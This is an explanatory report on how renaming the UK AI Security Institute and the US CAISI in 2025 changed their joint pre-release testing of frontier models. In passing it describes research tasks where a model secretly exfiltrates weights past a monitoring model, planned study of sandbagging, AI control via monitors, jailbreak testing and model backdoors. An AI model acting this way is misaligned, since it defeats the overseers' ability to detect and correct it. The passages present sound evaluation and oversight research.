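# How the 2025 renamings of the UK and US AI institutes affected their joint testing of AI models

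## What did the two institutes do together before they were renamed?

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) were government bodies that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both date from November 2023. They worked mainly on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that were among the most capable at the time, and tried to get access to them before their public release. In 2024 the institutes jointly tested two frontier models. The UK renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

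Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the British institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Ministers had already included security in its remit before the renaming, writing that "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

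The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department said it would set up the institute through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and standards. The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to run tests, and coordinate with its British counterpart.

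Neither institute could force a developer to hand over a model. In Britain, access depended on commitments companies made at Bletchley to allow testing before deployment, which ministers welcomed in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023). In May 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science and technology committee was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had failed to get access to unreleased models. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, linked the committee's concern to the "absence of powers of compulsion". The government responded in January 2025 by promising to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to another law firm, Wiggin, this would only have strengthened AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration", and AISI was still seeking access agreements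 with developers. In October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan still described the testing as voluntary, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

US AISI also relied on developers' voluntary cooperation to test their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, included a plan to give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with the UK's AISI. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) pointed out that the agreements had no legal force. Two months later, a White House memorandum on national security told US AISI to pursue testing of at least two frontier models within 180 days, according to a summary by the Center for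 Health Security (2024), a biosecurity research group. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described this instruction as "subject to private sector cooperation".

So a joint test needed three parties to agree, and one of them was a private company with a release date.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities or safeguards before the developer releases it. Much of what follows comes from *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year of testing, and from the technical reports on the two joint tests.

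Testing starts with the developer agreeing to give the evaluators access to the model for a limited period. AISI wanted much more than the version customers would get. It also asked for a "helpful only" version (roughly, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further on particular tasks. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the company's own testers and guarantees that the company would not log the test questions. The developer decides how much of this to grant.

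Most of the preparation happens before the model arrives, because its release may be close. AISI's staff wrote down in advance their methods, scoring rules, points of comparison and the general form of the headline findings. They called this preregistration. They also gave each company and each exercise a code name to keep word of an unreleased model from spreading.

The evaluators then test the model's capabilities. In biology, the model might answer questions about practical laboratory research, such as how to interpret a DNA sequence or read a table in a scientific paper. In cybersecurity, it might attempt a "capture the flag" challenge, where it must find a piece of text (the "flag") hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For autonomous software work, the evaluators might ask it to fix code, or to make another machine-learning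 model faster or more accurate.

For many of these tasks the model works as an agent, taking actions with software tools instead of just answering. In their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the process as a loop. The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model proposes a next action. The software runs that action in an isolated computer environment, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

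The institutes often gave a model several attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if at least one attempt worked. They called this measure Pass@N, where N is the number of attempts. It is a sensible choice for assessing misuse, because someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

A low score can mean a weak model or a badly designed test, and evaluators spend much of their time trying to tell which. Staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks, read through the results by hand, and fixed any prompts or environments that were holding the model back, then ran the full set. OpenAI's o1 took an extra round because the early version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, according to the institutes' joint report on that model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff adapted their software,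 ran everything, found remaining bugs, and ran everything again. Both institutes still expected real users, who have more time, to get more out of the models than staff had, so the scores seem best treated as rough lower bounds.

How long testing takes depends on the results. AISI described a tiered system that starts with a few days of automated tests. A surprising result leads to one or two weeks of closer manual work, and a large jump in capability could call for several weeks of expert probing, perhaps with studies of whether people do a harmful task better with the model than without it. AISI called the tiers a work in progress, and a developer in a hurry may not leave time for the later ones.

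Safeguards are the measures a developer builds in to stop a model from giving dangerous help or being misused. To test them, evaluators try "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get around the safeguards, and measure how often the model answers a request it should have refused. Capability tests measure what the model can do, and refusals interfere with them by hiding what the model knows. A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other. A model that knows nothing useful about pathogens is not very dangerous even if its safeguards are weak, but the same safeguards on a more capable model could be a serious problem.

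Safeguards may also be harder for two governments to judge together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* acknowledged that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that standards differ between countries, including Britain and the United States. Whether a model can find a flag on a server doesn't depend on such standards.

Finally, the evaluators give their findings to the developer, ideally before release, when there is still time to fix problems. The developer decides what to do with them. The institutes may then publish a report, but often they don't. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explained that the institute could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material. The institute also insisted that its tests were not "government safety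 certificates".

### The joint evaluations of 2024

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information where laws and contracts allowed.

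As a first step, in June 2024 AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and US AISI received the results, according to *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024). By the autumn, both institutes were testing unreleased models themselves, which was more than the memorandum required.

Before Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, the two institutes tested its biological capabilities, its cyber capabilities, its software and AI development capabilities, and the effectiveness of its safeguards. They published their joint report on 19 November. They also tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, in the first three domains but not safeguards, possibly because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. They published that joint report on 18 December. Anthropic's *Claude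 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both acknowledge the testing.

The scores are of little use now because AI models have improved so much. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024, and 50% of the time by the publication of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. How the institutes worked together still matters, because it is the standard for judging what came after the renamings. Five features are useful for that comparison: shared access, shared tests, a joint published report, staff exchange, and a scope wider than national security. In 2024 the institutes did well on some of these and less well on others.

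Shared access was the clearest success. Before each model's release, both institutes tested it for a limited period and gave the developer their findings. This was a change from June, when one institute did the testing and the other received the results.

It is more doubtful that the institutes had **shared tests**. It would be fair to say that they shared methods and tools but ran mostly separate tests. The news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), with good reason, since the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". In cybersecurity, for example, US AISI used 40 publicly available challenges, while AISI used 47, of which the UK side had kept 32 private. The institutes did work together on methods and interpretation, and for o1 US AISI adapted its cyber tests to run on Inspect, the open-source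 testing software that AISI had built.

The institutes published two joint reports. AISI withheld its biology findings from both, so the biology sections contain only American results. The reports also undercount the joint work. AISI wrote in November 2024, before the first report appeared, that it had already conducted "several joint testing exercises with the US government". If the institutes did joint work in 2024 that they did not publish, a later period without a joint report does not prove that they had stopped.

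The evidence is weakest for **staff exchange**. The memorandum only committed the institutes to explore it, though the U.S. Department of Commerce promised "expert personnel exchanges" outright in the headline of its announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office, as its *Fourth progress report* noted in May 2024. The office put British staff closer to American developers, but it was not an exchange of staff with US AISI.

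On paper, the institutes' partnership extended beyond national security. Raimondo said that it would cover all kinds of risk, "whether to our national security or to our broader society". UK AISI also studied risks to society in its own research. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told that they were less well off.

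The two joint evaluations included nothing like that experiment, and most of their domains concerned security. For o1, US AISI had help from experts at the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In its memorandum of October 2024, months before either institute changed its name, the White House had asked for tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. The joint testing was already narrower than what the institutes had said they would cover, so the renamings don't fully explain the focus on security afterwards.

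## What did each government change besides the name?

Both governments kept their institutes testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, the main dangers examined in the 2024 joint evaluations. Most of the changes concerned other work. Britain had its institute stop working on bias and start working on crime. The United States stopped describing its institute's work as safety and gave it jobs that the British institute doesn't have, such as checking Chinese models for censorship and opposing foreign regulation of American companies.

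American policy had shifted first. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and soon rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he was not there "to talk about AI safety". The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, found Britain's refusal more surprising. He thought the renaming of AISI that same week was part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

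Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, gave a different explanation in an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN. He said he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He also said that Britain had accepted most of what was offered in Paris, but that the main agreement didn't address his national security concerns. The timing makes Meyer's reading plausible. Kyle never said that pleasing Washington was a reason, but he would have been unlikely to say so in public.

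### What Britain changed

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". It listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

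The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. This extended AISI's remit, since the evaluation priorities in its 2023 founding paper had included cyber-criminality but not fraud or child abuse.

Kyle also promised closer work with defence and security bodies. AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of frontier models, meaning those that could help with medicine or with weapons. It would also build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It is unclear how much of this was new. In Munich Kyle said that AISI "will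 collaborate" with the defence laboratory. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with it. The collaboration either began within those ten days or was already under way when he spoke in Munich.

Kyle also said, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly AI can advance. He said Britain would not discuss the results of these tests publicly, but "we will share them with our allies". He didn't name the United States, but it is hard to imagine that he meant to exclude it. Kyle renamed the institute in the same speech in which he promised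 to share more test results.

Kyle also tried to reassure companies, saying the testing was "not a barrier to market access" or a "blocker to innovation". This was consistent with AISI's founding paper, which had ruled out a regulatory role, and it probably made the institute easier for the new American administration to accept.

Bias was the only subject that Kyle clearly removed from AISI's work. He said in Munich that its staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not looking into freedom of speech. Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias instead and had no reply by the time he published. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce it, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the wider economy adopt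 AI responsibly. Neither looks like a replacement for what AISI could do, because neither, as Kyle described them, involves testing frontier models before their release.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Meyer that the government "appears to be signaling" that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. He worried that a narrower approach would leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through AISI.

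### Did AISI's work stay the same?

In the press release, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, likewise said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

AISI's early documents support most of this, but not the part about bias. In 2023 the UK government set out four areas for the institute's evaluations: dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; the strength of a system's safeguards; loss of control, where a model might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist intervention; and societal impacts. Under societal impacts, ministers listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", as well as harm to privacy and democracy. *Prime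 Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's launch announcement, gave bias and misinformation as its examples of the social harms the institute would explore.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had begun to carry out this plan by early 2024, when it reported that it had recruited Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its "societal impacts work". Meyer noted that AISI had also invited grant applications on bias and similar subjects. So AISI's work had always gone beyond security, and Kyle was describing its largest priorities as its only ones.

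The critics also got some things wrong. Meyer wrote that AISI was no longer watching societal risks at all and "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". But in Munich Kyle said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He added that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could match people at most intellectual work), "would be catastrophic". In his letter to Onwurah, he also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", not just from people misusing them.

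AISI's research after the renaming is a better test of continuity. About three months after the change, it published a research agenda, which techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wrote about in early May. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Only the first three are security subjects in the ordinary sense.

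The autonomous systems team continued the work on loss of control. It had built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model had to do a legitimate job while smuggling out another model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a monitoring model detecting it. The team also planned to study "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

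Two further teams worked on solutions, and their research went far beyond a narrow security agenda. The control team studied how to prevent harm from a model whose goals don't match its developers' intentions, for example by having another model monitor it. The alignment team looked for ways to keep AI systems honest even when they become far more capable than people.

AISI also kept studying AI's effects on society. The human influence team ran experiments with volunteers on persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. In one study, a person or an AI system plays a detective who has to work out another player's gender from a text conversation, while that player tries to be honest or deceptive. The societal resilience team, new in 2025, would track how people and businesses use AI and look for problems such as overreliance on it, disruption to the labour market, or many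 AI agents destabilising a financial market through their interactions.

None of the six areas covers bias or discrimination. In a 2024 experiment, AISI compared the career advice a model gave to richer and poorer families. In its 2025 agenda, AISI still planned to study AI models' advice on careers, as well as on health and relationships, but focused on whether the advice improved or harmed people's wellbeing. As AISI described it, the planned research no longer covered whether richer and poorer people get different advice.

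The criminal misuse team followed through on the Munich announcement by testing whether AI models would help with crimes. AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for technical help, such as how to embezzle from a company without triggering its internal controls. Researchers reworded and repeated these requests to make a larger set, then put them to a variety of models. Another language model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. AISI acknowledged that these early tests were limited because they used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would help, not whether its help would make a criminal more successful.

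The AI Security Institute has kept its wider agenda. In 2026 it still listed alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, and Summerfield was still its research director. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter each on loss of control and societal impacts. Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change was therefore mostly right, with bias as the exception and crime as the main addition.

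Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, worried less about what AISI would stop doing than about its new closeness to defence. AI companies were starting to offer their models for military use, and she argued that these models could themselves threaten national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate this. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems for use too early, and said that evaluation had to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

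Khlaaf's last point had some merit, because the government used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its model Claude could improve public services. The government's Sovereign AI unit, rather than AISI, made the agreement, which gives some separation. But the same government was now both looking for uses for Claude and testing it for dangers. Khlaaf didn't show that this had made any evaluation more lenient, and it would be hard for an outsider to show, since AISI keeps many of its results private.

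### What the United States changed

In late 2024, before Trump took office, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename the US institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. US AISI did not take part in the Paris summit in February 2025. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had chosen a name that kept the word "safety". Someone who had seen an early draft of the announcement told Axios that the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international work.

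On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but he also said that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day. The six tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI are more informative than his rhetoric.

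CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. This task matters most for joint testing with Britain because it covers the testing US AISI did on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He didn't mention models' ability to develop software and AI, which the institutes had also tested together in 2024.

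The word "demonstrable" seems intended to keep CAISI away from more speculative dangers, but it is vague. Researchers can demonstrate that a current AI system deceives its operators in a test, even though no one can demonstrate today that a future system will escape human control. The phrase "such as" also leaves room for risks that aren't listed.

CAISI would work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help companies develop voluntary standards. US AISI had a similar job, but Lutnick's wording narrowed it to security and left out standards for authenticating AI-generated content, one of the institute's original purposes.

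**Foreign competition.** Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". Testing foreign models resembles what Kyle asked of AISI, but working out who is ahead is closer to economic or intelligence analysis.

CAISI would look for security flaws and hostile influence in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone get into a system or make it misbehave, perhaps with a secret phrase. A foreign model with a backdoor could still perform well on every ordinary test.

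CAISI was to develop and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. This was not entirely new, as security agencies had already helped US AISI test o1.

The last task was to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified this as a new international focus. When US AISI published its strategy in May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce wanted to work with partners so that the rules for AI would come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", but by June 2025 it was treating other countries' rules mainly as a problem for American companies.

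Reporters and advocates disagreed about how large the change was, partly because some looked at the tasks and others at the reasons for them. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called CAISI's primary role "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the same view in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and thought the real challenge was to give CAISI enough resources and authority. He had reacted similarly to the British change in February, saying that the name might change "but the work needs to go on".

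Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, disagreed. They saw AI governance shifting from a focus on long-term risk and public accountability to one on speed and competition with other countries. They argued that testing for security flaws is well understood and measurable, but that a commitment to safety is broader and includes long-term risks and the possibility that new models could lead to catastrophe. They also pointed out that in March 2025 OpenAI had asked the government to turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. Lutnick's description of CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" is close to that request.

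Carvão and his co-authors analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. Nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of big technology companies' submissions favoured faster development. This is useful evidence that the administration's position was closer to the companies' than to civil society's, but it doesn't show how CAISI tests models.

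Carson and FedScoop had the better case about the tasks in June 2025, because Lutnick kept the agreements and the testing. A British evaluator working with CAISI on a cyber test would have noticed little difference. But Carvão and his colleagues were right that the purpose had changed. An institute ordered to help American companies win abroad may choose different things to test or different results to publish, even with the same methods.

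### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of recommended actions for federal agencies. It gave CAISI many more jobs than Lutnick had given it. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, counted seventeen in March 2026. The plan's text, listed as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, supports this count, although one of the seventeen is a sentence about national security evaluations that appears twice.

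Under the plan, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and other agencies. The White House listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, slightly more than Lutnick had. It reasoned that because American models were ahead, the dangers in them would show what adversaries would soon have. It also wanted federal agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could continue these evaluations.

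The plan made the assessment of Chinese models more political. CAISI would study them for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the evaluations where appropriate. In the same list of actions, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk. Kyle had taken AISI out of arguments about speech, whereas the US government involved CAISI in them, at least when the model was Chinese.

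Some of the jobs brought back subjects that Lutnick had left out. The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that no one could reliably predict what a given system would do. It asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology, to start a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would study what happens inside AI models (known as interpretability), how to control AI systems, and how to make them harder to attack. Three weeks earlier, Carvão and his colleagues had asked what would happen to long-term safety research. The programme was a partial answer, but the White House justified it by the need to use AI in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake", and didn't mention the possibility of AI escaping human control.

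Much of CAISI's remaining work was to support other parts of government. It would help write guidance for agencies that wanted to run their own evaluations, and host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. It would contribute to security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work, and to a standard for the intelligence agencies on whether they can rely on AI. It would help companies protect their models from hackers and disloyal employees. It would also help prepare responses to AI incidents, share information on threats, and gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. AISI has relationships with British security bodies, but neither Kyle's announcements nor its research agenda contains a comparable list of duties.

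By March 2026 the work of promoting American AI had become very prominent. NIST (2026), in a presentation that month, gave CAISI five focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

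The list has no separate line for testing models for dangerous abilities, though secure deployment could cover it. CAISI was still doing such testing. That same month, ExecutiveGov described it as the government's main hub for evaluating frontier models and said it worked with companies before release. Even so, the list is the best evidence for the argument that the new name came with new priorities, and it is better evidence than Carvão and his colleagues had when they made that argument.

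CAISI's remit kept changing during 2026. In the summer, Trump issued an order asking companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before public release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. By November CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Under that name, NIST asked for comments on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. It also announced practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate very advanced systems. That sounds closer to AISI's work on loss of control than anything Lutnick had announced in 2025.

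### How far do the two remits still overlap?

The table compares what the two governments asked of their institutes, mainly in 2025, with what each institute had been set up to do.

| Subject | AISI | CAISI | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing of frontier models | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept | Kept, as "demonstrable risks" | Yes, and this is the largest overlap |
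| Loss of control | Kept; a large part of the research agenda | Missing in June 2025; related research added in July | In research methods more than in purpose |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Not among its tasks | No, neither works on it |
| Other effects on society | Kept, with new work on resilience | Not among its tasks | No |
| Crimes such as fraud and child abuse | Added | Not among its tasks | No |
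| Authenticating AI-generated content | Not a main task | Dropped | No |
| Models from rival countries | Added, with results for allies only | Added, with some results for the public | Yes, though CAISI also looks for censorship |
| Promoting national AI and standards abroad | Not among its tasks | Added | No |
| Opposing foreign regulation | Not among its tasks | Added | No, and it could cause conflict |

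The two governments' priorities overlap most in the subjects the institutes were already testing together. Kyle and Lutnick both picked out cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and both wanted models from other countries tested. If the partnership had depended only on shared concern about the same dangers, the renamings would have done it little harm, and might even have helped by moving both institutes further towards national security.

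The two governments differed more seriously over loss of control. Kyle wanted AISI to study dangers whose full extent "we don't yet know", while Lutnick wanted CAISI to focus on demonstrable ones. AISI could continue its own tests for self-copying or sandbagging, but it had less reason to expect an American partner for them, at least until the White House added control research to CAISI's tasks. Even then, the governments wanted the research for different reasons. The US wanted to know whether a system would behave predictably on a military mission, while AISI's control team was preparing for systems capable enough to get around human oversight.

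The two institutes differ even more on AI's effects on society, which Raimondo had included in the partnership when she announced it in 2024. AISI kept much of this work, but CAISI's new tasks include none of it. The change probably made little practical difference, because the two joint evaluations of 2024 hadn't covered such risks.

CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation could have brought it into conflict with AISI, since the British government might regulate American companies. AISI itself gave CAISI little reason to oppose it, because it had no power to block a model and Kyle had promised that its tests would not keep anyone out of the British market. But if a British law forced American developers to hand over their models, CAISI's instructions would seem to put it on the developers' side.

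AISI's research agenda named the US government among the partners with whom it most wanted to share findings. Lutnick's statement did not mention AISI or any other allied institute, and it mentioned foreign governments only as possible regulators. None of the seventeen tasks in the Action Plan was about testing models with an ally. CAISI could still work with AISI, but its published instructions no longer gave it a reason to do so.

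## Did the staff and the developers' agreements last?

CAISI's instructions contained little to support joint testing, so after June 2025 the work depended on the staff who knew how to do it and on the companies that supplied the models. Both institutes changed directors, the American one repeatedly, but some senior technical staff stayed much longer. The companies kept supplying unreleased models, even though the US rewrote its agreements with them and neither government could have forced them to cooperate.

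### The American institute's leaders

Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's first director, left on 5 February 2025 after about a year. She had overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the institute's work with its foreign counterparts, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025). She left nine days before Britain renamed its institute and four months before the US renamed hers, so the renamings are unlikely to be why she left. The change of president in January seems a more likely cause.

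For a few weeks the institute looked close to collapse. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, most of them new to their posts, all expected to lose their jobs, and that this would leave US AISI "gutted". The institute was only fifteen months old, so many of its staff were probably on probation. On 20 February, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute was "effectively done for".

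The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, Axios (2025) reported. Of these, 42 worked in the offices handling federal support for chip manufacturing, and none were technical staff. The people who ran model tests therefore kept their jobs, at least in that round. It is unclear how many later left voluntarily.

At least one senior technical leader, Paul Christiano, stayed. In 2024 the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named seven leaders, including Kelly, chief technology officer Elham Tabassi, and head of AI safety Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano still had that job in the summer of 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis by Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

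The 2024 team also had a head of international engagement, Mark Latonero. By 2026 the institute had six teams, none dedicated to relations with foreign institutes. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the Partnerships team handles work with international standards organisations and agreements with AI companies.

It is unclear who ran the institute day to day between Kelly's departure and the spring of 2026. NIST itself had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, when Lutnick renamed the institute, according to a NIST presentation (2025).

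In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

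Reports differ on whether Burns ever properly started as director. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through hiring. Either way, losing him was a bad sign for an institute that needs to recruit people who have worked at the companies it tests.

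The department next chose Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A department official then said the appointment had always been temporary, which the spokesman had not mentioned in April.

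Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but it is unclear whether it did. By 30 September the institute was using its newest name, CAISSI, and NIST described it as reporting directly to the NIST director.

So CAISI had three leaders or intended leaders between April and July 2026. This probably made joint work harder to arrange, since a joint test needs someone on each side who can commit staff at short notice and settle terms with the developer. The turnover may have mattered less once a test was under way. In September 2025, more than seven months after Kelly had left, NIST (2025) reported that the institutes had worked together that year on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

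### The British institute's leaders

AISI's leadership also changed, but more gradually. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, seven months after the renaming. This was presumably Adam Beaumont, whom AISI named as its director when it published his review of the year that December.

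The appointment of someone from an intelligence agency is weak evidence that AISI had narrowed its work to security. The choice fits the new name, but AISI kept its research on loss of control and on AI's effects on society after he arrived.

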